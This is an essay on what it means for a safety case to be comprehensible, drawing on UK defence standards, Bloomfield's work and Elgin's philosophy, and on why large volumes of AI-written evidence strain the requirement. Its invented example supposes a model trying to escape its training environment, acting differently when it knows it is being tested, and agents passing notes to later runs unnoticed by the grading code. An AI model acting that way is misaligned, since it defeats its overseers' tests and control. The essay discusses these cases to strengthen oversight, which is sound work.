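# The comprehensibility requirement for safety cases and its limits at the scale of AI development

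## What a safety case is and who has to read it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write safety cases for railways, military aircraft, nuclear plants and other systems that can kill people, and someone in authority uses the case to decide whether the system may go into service. Developers have recently begun to write them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) contributes to the debate about these cases, which has only just begun. The UK's Defence Standard 00-56 requires a safety case to be compelling, comprehensible and valid. AI development makes comprehensibility harder to achieve because AI systems can write test code and generate test records much faster than people can read them, so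 a developer can end up with a case that no person has followed in full.

Before safety cases, the regulator wrote detailed rules and the operator showed that it had obeyed them. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, traces the change to accidents such as the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster and the Clapham rail crash. The companies involved knew about safety and had standards to follow but, on Kelly's account, had failed to demonstrate that they had thought about the hazards thoroughly and systematically. Regulators responded by making operators responsible for arguing that their systems are acceptably safe. The reader's job therefore changed from checking compliance item by item, as an inspector checks a building against a construction code, to judging whether the conclusion of an argument follows.

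### Claims, arguments and evidence

Suppose a parent bakes a cake for a party, and one of the guests, Maya, has a peanut allergy. The parent claims that the cake is safe for Maya to eat. Two smaller claims support this one, that the ingredients contain no peanut and that the bowls and tins were clean. The packet labels are evidence for the first, and the parent's memory of running the dishwasher is weaker evidence for the second. The argument connects these two claims to the conclusion. Peanut could get into the cake through the ingredients or the kitchenware, and the parent has ruled out both.

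Kelly writes that argument without evidence is unfounded, and evidence without argument is unexplained. If Maya's mother found only a heap of packet labels on the table, she would have to guess what they were meant to prove. Kelly had reviewed a number of real safety cases and thought unexplained evidence was a common failing. These cases contained hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams of how component failures combine to cause an accident) but little explanation of how those pages related to the safety objectives.

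Suppose someone at the party cuts a peanut butter sandwich and then uses the same knife on the cake. The ingredients contain no peanut, the tins were clean, and every label is accurate, yet the cake is no longer safe for Maya. The knife is a defeater, a doubt or fact that, if it stands, breaks a step of the argument. Checking the labels more carefully would not have revealed it. Someone had to examine the argument and ask whether peanut could reach the cake by a route other than the ingredients or the tins.

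A real case has far too many steps to keep straight in prose, so practitioners often draw it. One common method is Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s. The rules are in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A second method, from the London consultancy Adelard, goes by the names of its parts: claims, arguments and evidence. The cake comes out like this in each:

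| In the cake case | In GSN | In claims, arguments and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The cake is safe for Maya to eat on Saturday | Goal (rectangle) | Claim |
| The ingredients contain no peanut | Goal (rectangle), below the first | Sub-claim |
| Argument over each way peanut could get in | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument |
| The packet labels | Solution (circle) | Evidence |
| There is no other way in | Assumption (oval marked "A") | Assumption, which counts as a kind of evidence |

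Lines with solid arrowheads run from each goal down to whatever supports it, and lines with hollow arrowheads attach the context and assumptions. Loops are forbidden, so a claim can't end up supporting itself. The knife undermines the argument at the last row of the table. In the working group's own example, the argument that engineers have eliminated every hazard similarly depends on an assumption that they have identified every credible hazard. The diagram makes it easy for a reader to see where to challenge the argument.

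The differences between the two notations matter little here. *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, traces both to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of how people argue in ordinary life. *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, part of the UK Ministry of Defence's online ASEMS safety guidance, treats GSN and claim trees as similar techniques. Bishop and colleagues also advise building one tree of claims about the system and a separate tree about the quality of the case itself, such as whether the evidence is trustworthy. For example, the claim that the ingredients contain no peanut belongs in the first tree, and the claim that the labels are accurate belongs in the second.

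Neither notation makes an argument true. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group says that a GSN diagram only documents what its author asserts, and that the reader has to decide whether the top claim has enough support. The group also describes these arguments as generally inductive, meaning the evidence makes the conclusion probable without proving it. In principle, a critic can always raise another objection.

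### The case and the report

People use "safety case" to mean either the whole argument with all of its evidence or the document given to a reader, which is properly called the safety case report. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the Ministry's procedure for defence projects, distinguishes the two. In that procedure, the case includes the hazard log, test results, audits, minutes, incident records and much else, some of which may be kept in different places. The report summarises the argument and evidence at a particular milestone, such as the start of trials or entry into service.

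Under the procedure, people sign only the report, and nobody can approve or authorise the body of evidence itself. A person who "agrees" a report vouches that it fairly represents the situation "within the scope of knowledge of the signatory", so even in conventional engineering a signature does not mean that the signatory has read all the evidence. It does presuppose that the evidence exists, that the report summarises it faithfully, and that a doubter can trace a statement back to the test or analysis it came from. The amount of evidence varies enormously, and the Ministry's range runs from a few pages for low-risk equipment to the requirements for a nuclear licence.

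Kelly points out that an organisation can have a document called the Safety Case, with all the expected headings, and still have no safety case, because the document contains no compelling argument.

### Who reads it, and what each reader needs

The first readers of a safety case are its authors, who usually work for the company that builds the system. They need access to everything and some ability to read their own work as a stranger would. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that authors easily skip steps that seem obvious to them. It recommends that someone in the organisation take the role of the person who must accept the case and ask what that person would find unconvincing.

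The assessor is a person or body, independent of the authors, who judges whether the case holds. This is the most demanding reading anyone does. The working group lays it out in stages, and the order is deliberate:

1. Work out what the argument is: its claims, strategies, assumptions and evidence.
2. Check its form, looking for circular reasoning, claims with nothing beneath them and evidence with no evident role. Software can do some of this.
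3. Ask whether the authors have spelled out enough for a reader to understand each step.
4. Attack it. Does the evidence cover the whole conclusion? Do two supposedly independent lines of support share a flawed model?
5. Audit the evidence, to see that it exists and really supports the claims that cite it.

An assessor who fails at the first stage has little reason to go on to the others, because they cannot criticise an inference they have not found. Reviewers complained to the working group that they often had to do "industrial archaeology" to find the argument. A regulator acting as assessor therefore needs much more technical detail than a manager, with references down to the low-level documents.

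The decision-maker accepts the remaining risk and allows training, deployment or operation to proceed. In ASEMS, this reader gets a concise summary of how strong and complete the argument is and why the system is safe. Receiving only a summary does not make the decision-maker less responsible. Specialist advice or regulatory approval does not reduce the project's own responsibility, and if the case concludes that the system is not safe enough, a named official called the Duty Holder still has to decide whether to use it.

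Operators, who run the system from day to day, don't need most of the argument, but they have to know the conditions under which it holds. Maya's host, for example, would only need to be told to use a clean knife. The Ministry's template for a report therefore has a section for operators on operating limits and the main areas of risk.

The same roles are beginning to appear in AI companies. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers prepare a safety case before they start frontier reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the case would be reviewed by senior decision-makers, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom could veto the run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training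 AI models safer* quotes the company calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitting that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI had written in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before it is released.

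OpenAI has also brought in outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi describes agreements with four organisations whose work is meant to complement the company's safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to examine claims, such as the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. The assessors may see model checkpoints, source code and training data as each evaluation requires. Zvi considers this less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

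### An invented example

The following example and its numbers are invented. A developer has partly trained a model and wants permission to continue. Its staff have written a safety case with 400 claims, one of which is that the model does not try to escape the sealed computing environment in which it trains. The evidence is 200,000 transcripts, each a record of what an AI agent did during one test run, and 500,000 lines of AI-written code that set up the tests and grade the results. An outside body will assess the case, a senior manager will decide whether training continues, and the engineers who run the training are the operators.

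Reading the 400 claims at 15 minutes each takes 100 hours, or about three weeks of one person's time, which is manageable. Reading the evidence takes far longer. At 5 minutes each, the 200,000 transcripts take about 16,700 hours, or ten person-years if a person works 1,650 hours a year. The code, at 150 lines an hour, takes another 3,300 hours, or two person-years. A single reading of everything takes about 20,000 hours, not counting time to compare transcripts or run the code.

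Even at one minute per transcript, which is skimming, the transcripts alone would take two person-years to read. Apollo's team has a different assignment, but for scale, its six people working for four months also amount to two person-years. That is enough time to read this developer's code once, with none left for the transcripts.

To finish in two weeks, the developer would need roughly 315 readers, each of whom would see about 0.3% of the material. Someone would then have to combine their notes, and that person would again be relying on a summary.

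The manager will see a report in which the claim about escape is based on a count of the runs that the grading code flagged. If the code misses a certain kind of escape attempt, the count will be wrong, but all 400 claims will look the same. A person can therefore read the whole argument and still not know whether the evidence is any good. Must someone read that evidence too, or is there another good reason to believe the developer's conclusion?

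## What "comprehensible" means in safety standards

The UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56 requires a safety case to be comprehensible. The word has been in the standard since at least 2007, but the current edition still doesn't specify who has to comprehend the case or how much of it they have to understand.

### The phrase from 2007 to 2023

Under Issue 4 (2007) of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems*, the argument and evidence in a safety case must make "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe". *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, quotes this definition (SoBP stands for Standard of Best Practice). The same three adjectives appear in the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, which lists Issue 7 (February 2017) among its references, and in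 clause 10.2.2 of the current text of the standard, Part 1, Issue 8 (2023). Between Issues 4 and 8, the only change to the sentence was that "a given operating environment" became "a given environment".

In Issue 8, the UK Ministry of Defence replaced every "should" in Part 1's requirements with "shall" to avoid commercial ambiguity, and it explains that a requirement conveys "objectively verifiable criteria". A contractor must therefore ensure that its safety case is comprehensible, and there ought to be some way to verify this, but Part 1 doesn't provide one. It defines "safe", "harm" and "severity", but not "comprehensible" or the other two adjectives applied to the safety case. Part 2 of *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) gives guidance on complying with Part 1. The closest its annex on safety case reports comes to a definition is the advice that a report should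 achieve its purpose in a "clear, concise and unambiguous" way.

The guidance for Issue 4 had the same gap. Menon and colleagues list what managers should check before they accept a safety argument, such as whether it covers every safety requirement and whether its authors stated their assumptions and searched for evidence against their own conclusion. The list doesn't include whether the manager, or anyone else, can follow the argument. Menon and colleagues also define assurance as justifiable confidence in the truth of a safety claim, so by 2009 people working to the standard had a definition of assurance that didn't require comprehension, although their definition of a safety case did.

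### Any two without the third

In ordinary use, a case is compelling if it gives the reader strong enough reason to act on its conclusion, valid if its claims are true and the conclusion follows from them, and comprehensible if the reader can follow it. Logicians use "valid" to mean only that the conclusion follows from the claims. A case can have any two of these properties and lack the third.

Suppose the parent texts Maya's mother that there is no peanut in the ingredients, the tins and the knife were clean, and nothing else has touched the cake. The message is true, the conclusion follows, and a child could understand it. But the mother has never met this parent, and a mistake could put her daughter in hospital, so the case is comprehensible and valid but not compelling.

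Suppose the parent sends photographs of every label and of the tins coming out of the dishwasher. The mother reads it all in two minutes and is persuaded. The case is comprehensible and compelling, but it is wrong because someone has cut the cake with the knife used for the peanut butter sandwich.

Finally, the parent pays a food laboratory with an excellent record to test the cake. The laboratory sends back forty pages of mass spectrometry and concludes, correctly, that the cake contains no peanut protein. The mother now has a very good reason to let Maya eat it, although she can't follow any of the report. Her neighbour, a chemist, can follow all of it. A comprehensibility requirement is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who must be able to understand the safety case.

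One might object that the laboratory's reputation persuaded the mother, and the safety case didn't. On that view, a case can't compel a reader who can't follow it, so every compelling case is already comprehensible and the word "comprehensible" is redundant. The standard's drafters presumably disagreed, although drafters do sometimes include redundant words.

Of these, the laboratory report is closest to the developer's position in the invented example. The 200,000 transcripts may well support the claim that the model does not try to escape, and a sensible person may have good reason to think so, but no one has followed them all. The equivalent of the photographs would be a fluent two-page summary of the evidence written by an AI system. The manager may understand it perfectly and believe it, even though the grading code behind it is faulty.

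### What the neighbouring clauses imply

Outside the definition, the word appears in only one other place in Part 1, a note to the clauses on safety cases. There the UK Ministry of Defence advises contractors that a single case might reduce complexity and so improve comprehensibility, but might also become too large. On balance, it recommends a single case where possible.

In this note, the Ministry must be using "comprehensible" to mean a property of the whole safety case, and one that comes in degrees. If the word meant only "plainly worded", the size of the case wouldn't matter, because adding sentences doesn't make the existing ones less plain.

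The note also suggests why a developer can't just split an oversized case into smaller ones. Suppose the developer splits 200 of its 400 claims into two cases of 100 claims each, one about escape and one about server security. Each takes 25 hours to read. The escape case assumes that the servers are secure, and the security case assumes that the model isn't attacking them from inside. Each case looks fine on its own, but together their reasoning is circular, and only someone who has read both will notice.

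Other clauses make the safety case larger. Under clause 10.2.11, the contractor must demonstrate that the arguments and evidence are "sound, comprehensive and trustworthy". Under clause 10.2.10, it must supply diverse evidence so that an error in one item doesn't invalidate the argument. The demand for comprehensive evidence conflicts with the demand for a comprehensible case. If the developer runs another 200,000 tests, its evidence becomes more comprehensive but takes another 16,700 hours to read.

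The UK Ministry of Defence also requires contractors to record the assumptions, data, judgements and calculations behind their estimates and evaluations of risk, so that people can review and reconstruct them (clauses 9.8.4 and 9.9.3). Suppose the grading code flagged 12 of the 200,000 runs, and the developer puts the rate of escape attempts at 0.006%. To reconstruct that figure, an auditor needs the transcripts, the exact version of the code and the rule for counting a flag. The auditor can then run the code and get 12 again without learning whether it catches every kind of escape attempt. Reviewing is harder than reconstructing, because the auditor has to examine the developer's recorded judgement that the code was good enough and decide whether to agree. A machine can do the reconstruction without anyone understanding it, so being able to repeat a calculation doesn't show that anyone comprehends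 it.

Contractors must also write their safety case reports so that a reader could "in principle" start from the report and reach the complete safety case (clause 10.3.2). In its guidance, the UK Ministry of Defence goes slightly further and expects a reader to be able to trace all the evidence and detailed arguments behind the conclusions. Both passages concern access to the material, and a reader can have access to 200,000 transcripts without having read them.

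Clause 10.2.2 requires the safety case to be comprehensible, but the UK Ministry of Defence may not receive it. Issue 8 places the safety case inside a larger information set, which holds everything from the design and its analysis that bears on safety. The contractor may keep both and deliver only reports and summaries, so the official who accepts the risk might never open the full case. If the Ministry later wants another company to take over support of the system, it has to write delivery of the safety case into the contract. The most natural readers of the full case are the contractor's own engineers and, where the Ministry appoints one, an independent safety auditor, whom the contractor must give reasonable access.

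### Where machine learning breaks the chain

Engineers normally trace a safety requirement down to the part of the system that fulfils it. If a vehicle must brake within a fifth of a second of a command, they can identify the software module responsible and the lines of code within it that implement the requirement. The UK Ministry of Defence calls this traceability fundamental, because without it nobody can understand how low-level activities help satisfy the requirements.

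A machine-learning system has no such lines. Its behaviour comes from a very large number of numerical settings that training adjusted, and no engineer can point to the ones that stop it from trying to escape. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts this in two notes. Where contractors can't track a requirement through to the implementation, they must preserve its intent and document their approach in the safety management plan. They must also provide "alternative arguments" so that the record of hazards remains valid.

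This concession is real but narrow, because it covers only the link from a requirement to the software. It doesn't cover the link from a claim to its evidence, which the developer can preserve by having each transcript cite the claim it supports. Clause 10.2.2 also still applies, so the contractor's alternative argument has to be as comprehensible as the one it replaces. If anything, comprehensibility matters more here, because a reader who can't check the mechanism has only the argument to go on.

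The Ministry is more relaxed about the volume of evidence. It expects systems with machine-learning components to produce significant amounts of data in service, and calls automated logging and analysis of that data "a vital tool". In the next note, it adds that much of the analysis will probably need operational or engineering judgement as well as statistics. Both notes concern monitoring after a system has entered service, so they don't directly permit a developer to leave its test transcripts unread. But they show that the Ministry sees no contradiction between requiring a comprehensible safety case and having software analyse data before people do.

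In the older guidance, Menon and colleagues use the term "assurance deficit" for any uncertainty or lack of information that affects confidence in a claim. They consider such deficits almost inevitable and allow a contractor to justify one if the cost of addressing it is out of proportion to the benefit. A developer could argue that the unread transcripts are such a deficit, and that 16,700 hours of reading would bring too little benefit. But to make that argument honestly, the developer would need some idea of what the reading would reveal, which is hard to know before anyone has read the transcripts.

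### Standards that leave the word out

Some well-established safety practice doesn't use the word "comprehensible", and some doesn't require a safety case. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, does not explicitly require one. The UK Ministry of Defence points this out to contractors who want to use the standard, and they have to construct the case themselves from the documents that the IEC process produces.

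In commercial aviation, according to the Military Aviation Authority, the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each make a separate safety argument for their own area, and no one owns a single case for the whole. The Authority thinks this works because the context of commercial flying is clearly defined, stable and well understood, whereas the uses of military aircraft vary widely. Frontier AI developers also lack that stability, so commercial aviation's record is weak evidence that they could manage without anyone who understands how the parts fit together.

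The wording varies across fields where safety cases are compulsory or customary. Adelard's definition calls for a "convincing and valid" argument. "Convincing" implies a reader, but an author's reputation can convince someone who hasn't read the argument. Under the UK nuclear regulator's Safety Assessment Principles, a case should be accurate, objective and demonstrably complete for its intended purpose. The regulator's guidance for its inspectors adds that the case should be intelligible to those who will use it. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, the international standard for assurance cases (which include safety cases), specifies the parts a case must contain but not the quality of their contents. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, also calls for claims supported by argument and evidence.

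In this wording, "valid", "accurate" and "complete" describe how the safety case relates to the system, whereas "comprehensible" and "intelligible" describe how it relates to a reader. A case could be valid, accurate and complete even if no human had ever read it. "Convincing" and "compelling" are harder to classify, because people disagree about whether someone can have good reason to believe a case they haven't followed.

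### Four demands in one word

When people argue about whether a safety case is comprehensible, they may be making any of four demands, and a case can meet one and fail the next. Here is how an assessor could test for each of them in the invented example:

| Demand | A test on the developer's case |
|---|---|
| Readable wording | Show a competent engineer any one of the 400 claims and ask what it means |
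| A traceable structure | Pick a claim and find the transcripts, code and settings behind it, or pick a transcript and find its claim |
| Steps that one person can check | Ask whether one person could go through every inference and every piece of evidence |
| A grasp good enough to predict and challenge | Change one fact about the tests and ask which claims no longer hold |

**Readable wording** is the authors' responsibility to every reader, though different readers may need different documents. The UK Ministry of Defence has contractors write a short "command summary" for whoever carries the risk in service, and says in its guidance that commanding officers need not receive even the full safety case report. Readable wording is also the easiest demand for an AI developer to meet, since a language model can quickly put 400 claims into plain English, but this doesn't make the claims true.

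**A traceable structure** is again the authors' responsibility, but its main user is the assessor. Clear sentences are no substitute for it. The Military Aviation Authority found that air safety cases all too often presented evidence without explaining it, the failing Kelly described. This fits the complaint about "impenetrable paper" in the review of the Nimrod crash. Of the four demands, this one scales best. Following a single link takes a few minutes whether there are 200 transcripts or 200,000. Software can confirm that every link leads somewhere, but someone still has to judge whether the linked transcript supports the claim.

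**Steps that one person can check** is the strictest demand of the four. A case that meets it is surveyable, meaning short and plain enough for one person to check every step. The developer's case isn't, because one person would need about twelve years to read it once. But the standard does not appear to require anyone to meet this demand. The UK Ministry of Defence requires an information set that is good enough for others to review and repeat all the safety-relevant work, but doesn't specify that one reviewer must do it all. It also requires whoever carries out safety tasks to be competent, whether that is an individual, a team or an organisation. A warship's safety case would very likely not be surveyable either. Critics who call AI evidence incomprehensible because no individual could read it are therefore holding AI developers to a stricter rule than clause 10.2.2.

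The standard leaves room for a group to comprehend a case that no member could check alone, but it doesn't follow that the developer has complied. A warship's engineers can divide the checking so that somebody competent has looked at each part. The developer has 200,000 transcripts and two weeks to read them, so nobody has looked at some parts of the evidence. The standard gives much less guidance on evidence that the whole group has skipped.

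An assessor needs a grasp of the argument good enough to predict and challenge, which is close to what the philosopher Catherine Elgin means by understanding. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, a safety case report should include evidence that someone has challenged the robustness of its justification and looked for counter-evidence. Nobody can do that to an argument if they have only followed its steps.

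The commander needs some of the reasoning too. The Ministry wants the command summary to help commanders make balanced decisions if they unexpectedly have to operate the system outside its design limits. For each limit on safe use, it also wants the safety case report to explain what happens to safety if nobody enforces it. A bare list of limits wouldn't help a commander decide whether to exceed one. A pilot whose aircraft has a maximum speed, for example, needs to know the reason for that limit, but not the flight-test data. If the wings start to flutter just above that speed, a pilot escaping from a missile should think very hard before exceeding it. If the limit is there because nobody tested the aircraft any faster, the pilot may reasonably take the chance.

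The manager in the invented example could face a similar decision if, halfway through training, an engineer asked to open one network connection for a day so that the model could download some data. All 200,000 transcripts come from tests in a sealed environment, so the evidence about escape doesn't cover that day. A manager who knows how the tests were run can see this without having read any of the transcripts, while someone who had read thousands but never asked what conditions the tests held fixed could easily approve the request.

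## The view that people must understand the case

In *Understanding* (2026), Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, argues that safety cases exist to give people the kind of understanding that the manager needs to judge the engineer's network request. He describes their original purpose as "demonstrating and communicating understanding" and fears that they have lost it, or soon will. He and John Rushby devised Assurance 2.0, a method for building and testing safety cases with explicit claims, evidence, defeaters and confidence.

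Bloomfield starts from one of the UK nuclear regulator's fundamental principles, which he generalises to other fields. Under this principle, people who make decisions about a dangerous system should understand the relevant risks well enough to make valid decisions and accept responsibility for the results. They use the safety case to show that they understand those risks. The principle doesn't necessarily require them to read every document.

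Most people who want to automate safety cases ask whether a tool can produce them faster, more consistently and at lower cost. Bloomfield wants them also to ask whether readers end up understanding more or less. He thinks a tool that improves production but reduces understanding might be a net loss, even if its output were formally correct. Regulators could then receive a growing number of coherent documents that nobody understands, a prospect he calls industrialised "persuasive paperwork".

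He also thinks that some of the difficulty of writing a safety case is worth keeping. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (2025), a set of slides, he distinguishes people who produce a good case because they struggle from people who produce one despite struggling. An engineer will learn a lot about the escape tests by spending a week trying to explain why they cover shared file storage, but very little by spending it renumbering 400 claims. A tool that does the renumbering saves time without losing anything useful, but if it also writes the explanation, nobody does the work that would have led them to notice a problem.

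The slides report a small experiment in which Bloomfield had Google's Gemini Pro turn each of 285 claims from real safety cases into a short logical formula and then back into English. The meaning changed or disappeared in 36 of them (13%). For example, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became "complexities". Newer models would probably do better, but Bloomfield also points out an error that this check can miss. If the model reads a bare mention of a threat assessment as a claim that the assessment is adequate, the formula and its English translation will both contain that mistake, so they will still match.

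Bloomfield still sees a role for automation, and has helped to build a tool that assembles safety cases from "theories", which are reusable patterns of argument. Reviewers would concentrate on whether each theory is sound and applies to the system, and "the rest is knitting". He warns that a theory may be as hard to understand as the case it was meant to simplify, and that reviewers who receive a finished case may miss out on the arguments and surprises they used to learn from.

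### Elgin's account of understanding

Bloomfield takes his account of understanding from the Harvard philosopher Catherine Elgin. In *Models in Scientific Understanding*, Elgin says that understanding a topic means endorsing a connected network of commitments that is based on fact, responds to evidence and lets a person reason and perhaps act. Bloomfield picks out five features of this account, each of which implies a requirement for safety cases.

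He begins with grasp, the ability to use an account. In *Replies*, Elgin (2020) describes a student with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. The student can use it to show why some planets seem to move backwards across the sky, and what would happen if Mercury were further from the sun. Elgin says that she understands the motion even if she can't put it into words. Reciting all 400 of the developer's claims isn't enough to meet this standard, but an assessor who can say which claims would fail if the grading code skipped a certain type of file has come much closer.

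Elgin also discusses a doctor who hears from an intern that a patient's tests show pancreatic cancer, and tells the patient without looking at the results. Even if the intern is right, the doctor seems irresponsible. The patient will ask what the diagnosis means for him and what would happen under different treatments, and he can fairly expect his doctor to know. A manager who approves a training run based only on a summary is in much the same position as the doctor.

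The commitments in an account must also support one another. Bloomfield, like Elgin, compares an account to a fabric rather than a single thread from evidence to conclusion. Elgin shows why this matters with the example of the Central Park Five, teenagers whom New York courts convicted of a crime they hadn't committed. Their confessions, made under duress, contradicted one another, and the accusations put them at two crime scenes too far apart for the time available. Someone who checked each confession separately, as an assessor might check each claim in a safety case, could have missed both problems.

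Checking claims one at a time has another weakness. If each of the developer's 400 claims has a 99% chance of being true and the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99^400, or about 1.8%. The developer should therefore expect a few false claims, and the manager needs to know whether the conclusion would still hold, which depends on how the claims fit together. If two separate barriers each prevent escape, one false claim may not affect the conclusion, but a false claim about the grading code could undermine everything that relies on its count.

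Elgin's third feature is that an account can include simplifications that are "true enough", which she calls felicitous falsehoods. For example, physicists calculate the pressure of a gas as if its molecules took up no space. This is false, but it makes the calculation possible and the error often doesn't matter. *The truth about better understanding?* defends the rival theory that understanding requires truth. An assessor doesn't have to settle this dispute, because Elgin wants people to use a simplification only where the error makes no difference, without believing it. A safety case should therefore specify where that is.

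Two useful simplifications can also be useless when combined. Elgin's example is the nucleus of an atom, which physicists sometimes treat as a drop of liquid and sometimes as a rigid shell. In the developer's case, the security team might treat the model as a determined attacker, while the testing team assumes that it behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Each assumption is reasonable for that team's work. But a determined attacker would behave well in tests, so nobody should rely on both assumptions in the same argument.

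The fourth feature, which Elgin calls exemplification, connects the account to the world. Bloomfield explains it with a swatch of cloth in a catalogue, which has a certain colour and also stands for that colour. Evidence works in a similar way if it has the feature it stands for. The 200,000 transcripts are samples of what the model does in a sealed test environment. If the model can tell that it is in a test, they may not represent how it behaves outside the test.

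Finally, people who understand something remain ready to revise their view of it, which can make others reluctant to rely on them. Elgin gives the example of asking at a bake sale whether the brownies contain nuts and being told, "I know they do not, but I could be wrong about that." If she had an allergy, she would be reluctant to take that person's word. A safety case full of admitted doubts could unsettle a manager in the same way. One remedy is to make the doubts specific. "There is no peanut in the cake, unless someone used the sandwich knife" is more useful to Maya's mother than a general warning, because she can ask about the knife.

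### Why a coherent account can be false

Scientists once explained heat as a fluid called caloric that flowed from hot things to cold ones. Elgin points out that a person can grasp this explanation completely, though it is wrong. She also considers a creationist who teaches the theory of evolution competently without accepting it. Elgin says this teacher understands the theory but not how life became so diverse. An assessor could likewise understand a safety case perfectly and be wrong about the system.

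Elgin therefore asks for more than coherence, as do Baumberger and Brun, two philosophers sympathetic to her view. Her test is whether an account is at least as reasonable as any available alternative. This doesn't fit safety decisions well, because a manager needs to know whether the risk is low enough, and even the best available account of a new AI model may be too poor to show that. Elgin partly concedes this when she says that the oracle at Delphi wouldn't have given anyone an understanding of the future just by outperforming rival oracles.

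Bloomfield repeats Elgin's observation that people who make things up struggle to keep their whole story coherent, because they have to ignore so much that they would normally take seriously. That difficulty offers less protection when an AI system writes the story. A language model can produce 400 mutually consistent claims in minutes, so their consistency is weak evidence that anybody has thought hard about them.

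Coherence can also make people slow to see something new. If they judge evidence by how well it fits what they already accept, they will be tempted to make surprising evidence fit. Bloomfield draws here on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, whose *Understanding and Politics* (1953) discusses totalitarian government. Many of her contemporaries took it for a familiar evil such as tyranny or conspiracy. The comparison seemed safe because it let them draw on what earlier generations had learned. But Arendt writes that the wisdom of the past "dies, so to speak, on our hands" when people honestly try to apply it. Bloomfield takes from her the idea of rupture, a moment when the established categories fail and forcing events into them misleads people.

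Suppose the developer's grading code has six labels for things that can go wrong in a test. In 40 runs, an agent leaves notes in a shared folder, and agents in later runs read them. None of the labels covers agents cooperating across tests, so the code labels these runs "untidy output", and the safety case remains coherent. Bloomfield would like reviewers to report even a vague sense that something doesn't fit, but the totals alone would not give a reviewer that sense.

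Arendt is an awkward ally for him, though. She opens her essay by rejecting the idea that people must understand totalitarianism before they can fight it, and describes understanding as an endless activity that never gives unequivocal results. A manager with two weeks to decide can't wait for such understanding to finish. Perhaps the two positions are compatible if stopping requires less understanding than going ahead. The manager could halt the run because of the strange notes without knowing what they meant, but would need to know much more before letting it continue.

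### The illusion of explanatory depth

If people must understand a safety case, someone has to find out whether they do, and asking them is unreliable. Bloomfield cites a 2002 study by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they taught participants to rate their own understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zip and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of these items, answered a question that required a grasp of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

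Participants gave lower estimates of how well they understood the mechanisms after trying to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for causal mechanisms than for facts such as the names of capital cities, for film plots, or for procedures such as cooking pasta. Later researchers have found it in experts as well as novices.

A safety case is largely about causal mechanisms, so assessors should worry about overestimating how well they understand it. People make this mistake partly because they confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses. A manager who asks how the escape test works may learn how to start it and where the results appear, and leave satisfied. AI tools could make this worse. *Illusions of Understanding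 in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they already know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system.

The evidence is limited, because few people have any reason to study a zip, whereas an assessor may spend weeks on a safety case. Rozenblit and Keil also measured how people rated their own understanding, and someone who lowers their rating from five to three hasn't necessarily made a bad decision. Asking assessors to explain the case might only make them humbler. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports that explaining one phenomenon also exposes people's illusion of understanding an unrelated one. An assessor who struggles to explain the server security might therefore lose confidence in the escape tests too, without finding out what is wrong with either.

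Keil's own conclusion was fairly hopeful. Laypeople's explanations are full of gaps, and those of professional scientists may not be so different, but Keil observes in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2012) that science somehow works anyway. He had already noted in *Folkscience* (2003) that people can judge and rely on a division of cognitive labour. His research gives Bloomfield good reason to distrust an assessor who merely feels sure, but it doesn't show that any one person has to understand the whole case.

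### Epistemic debt

Bloomfield's other main piece of evidence is a study of people who build something with AI and later have to manage without it. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) measures epistemic debt, the gap that opens when people acquire working software faster than they come to understand it. Sankaranarayanan randomly assigned 78 novice programmers (53 students and 25 recent coding bootcamp graduates) to three groups of 26.

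Participants had 90 minutes to build a web application for choosing courses. One group worked without AI. Another had unlimited use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, already an old model. The third group had the same model, but before inserting its code, they had to explain why the code worked, and a second AI model, GPT-4o, had to accept the explanation.

Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI for everyone and introduced a bug. The program no longer waited for the server to confirm a change, so a course could appear on the screen and then vanish when the user reloaded the page. Participants had 30 minutes to fix the bug.

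| Group | Average score of the application | Average building time | Repaired the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 65.2% | 88.4 minutes | 18 of 26 (69%) |
| Unrestricted AI | 92.4% | 48.2 minutes | 6 of 26 (23%) |
| AI with required explanations | 89.1% | 64.6 minutes | 16 of 26 (62%) |

The two AI groups built applications of about the same quality, but the people who had to explain the code were far better at repairing it. Their explanations also had to show thought. Of those that GPT-4o rejected, 62% only repeated the AI's wording or variable names. A company that lets managers sign a paraphrase of a safety case would not catch those who had only repeated its wording.

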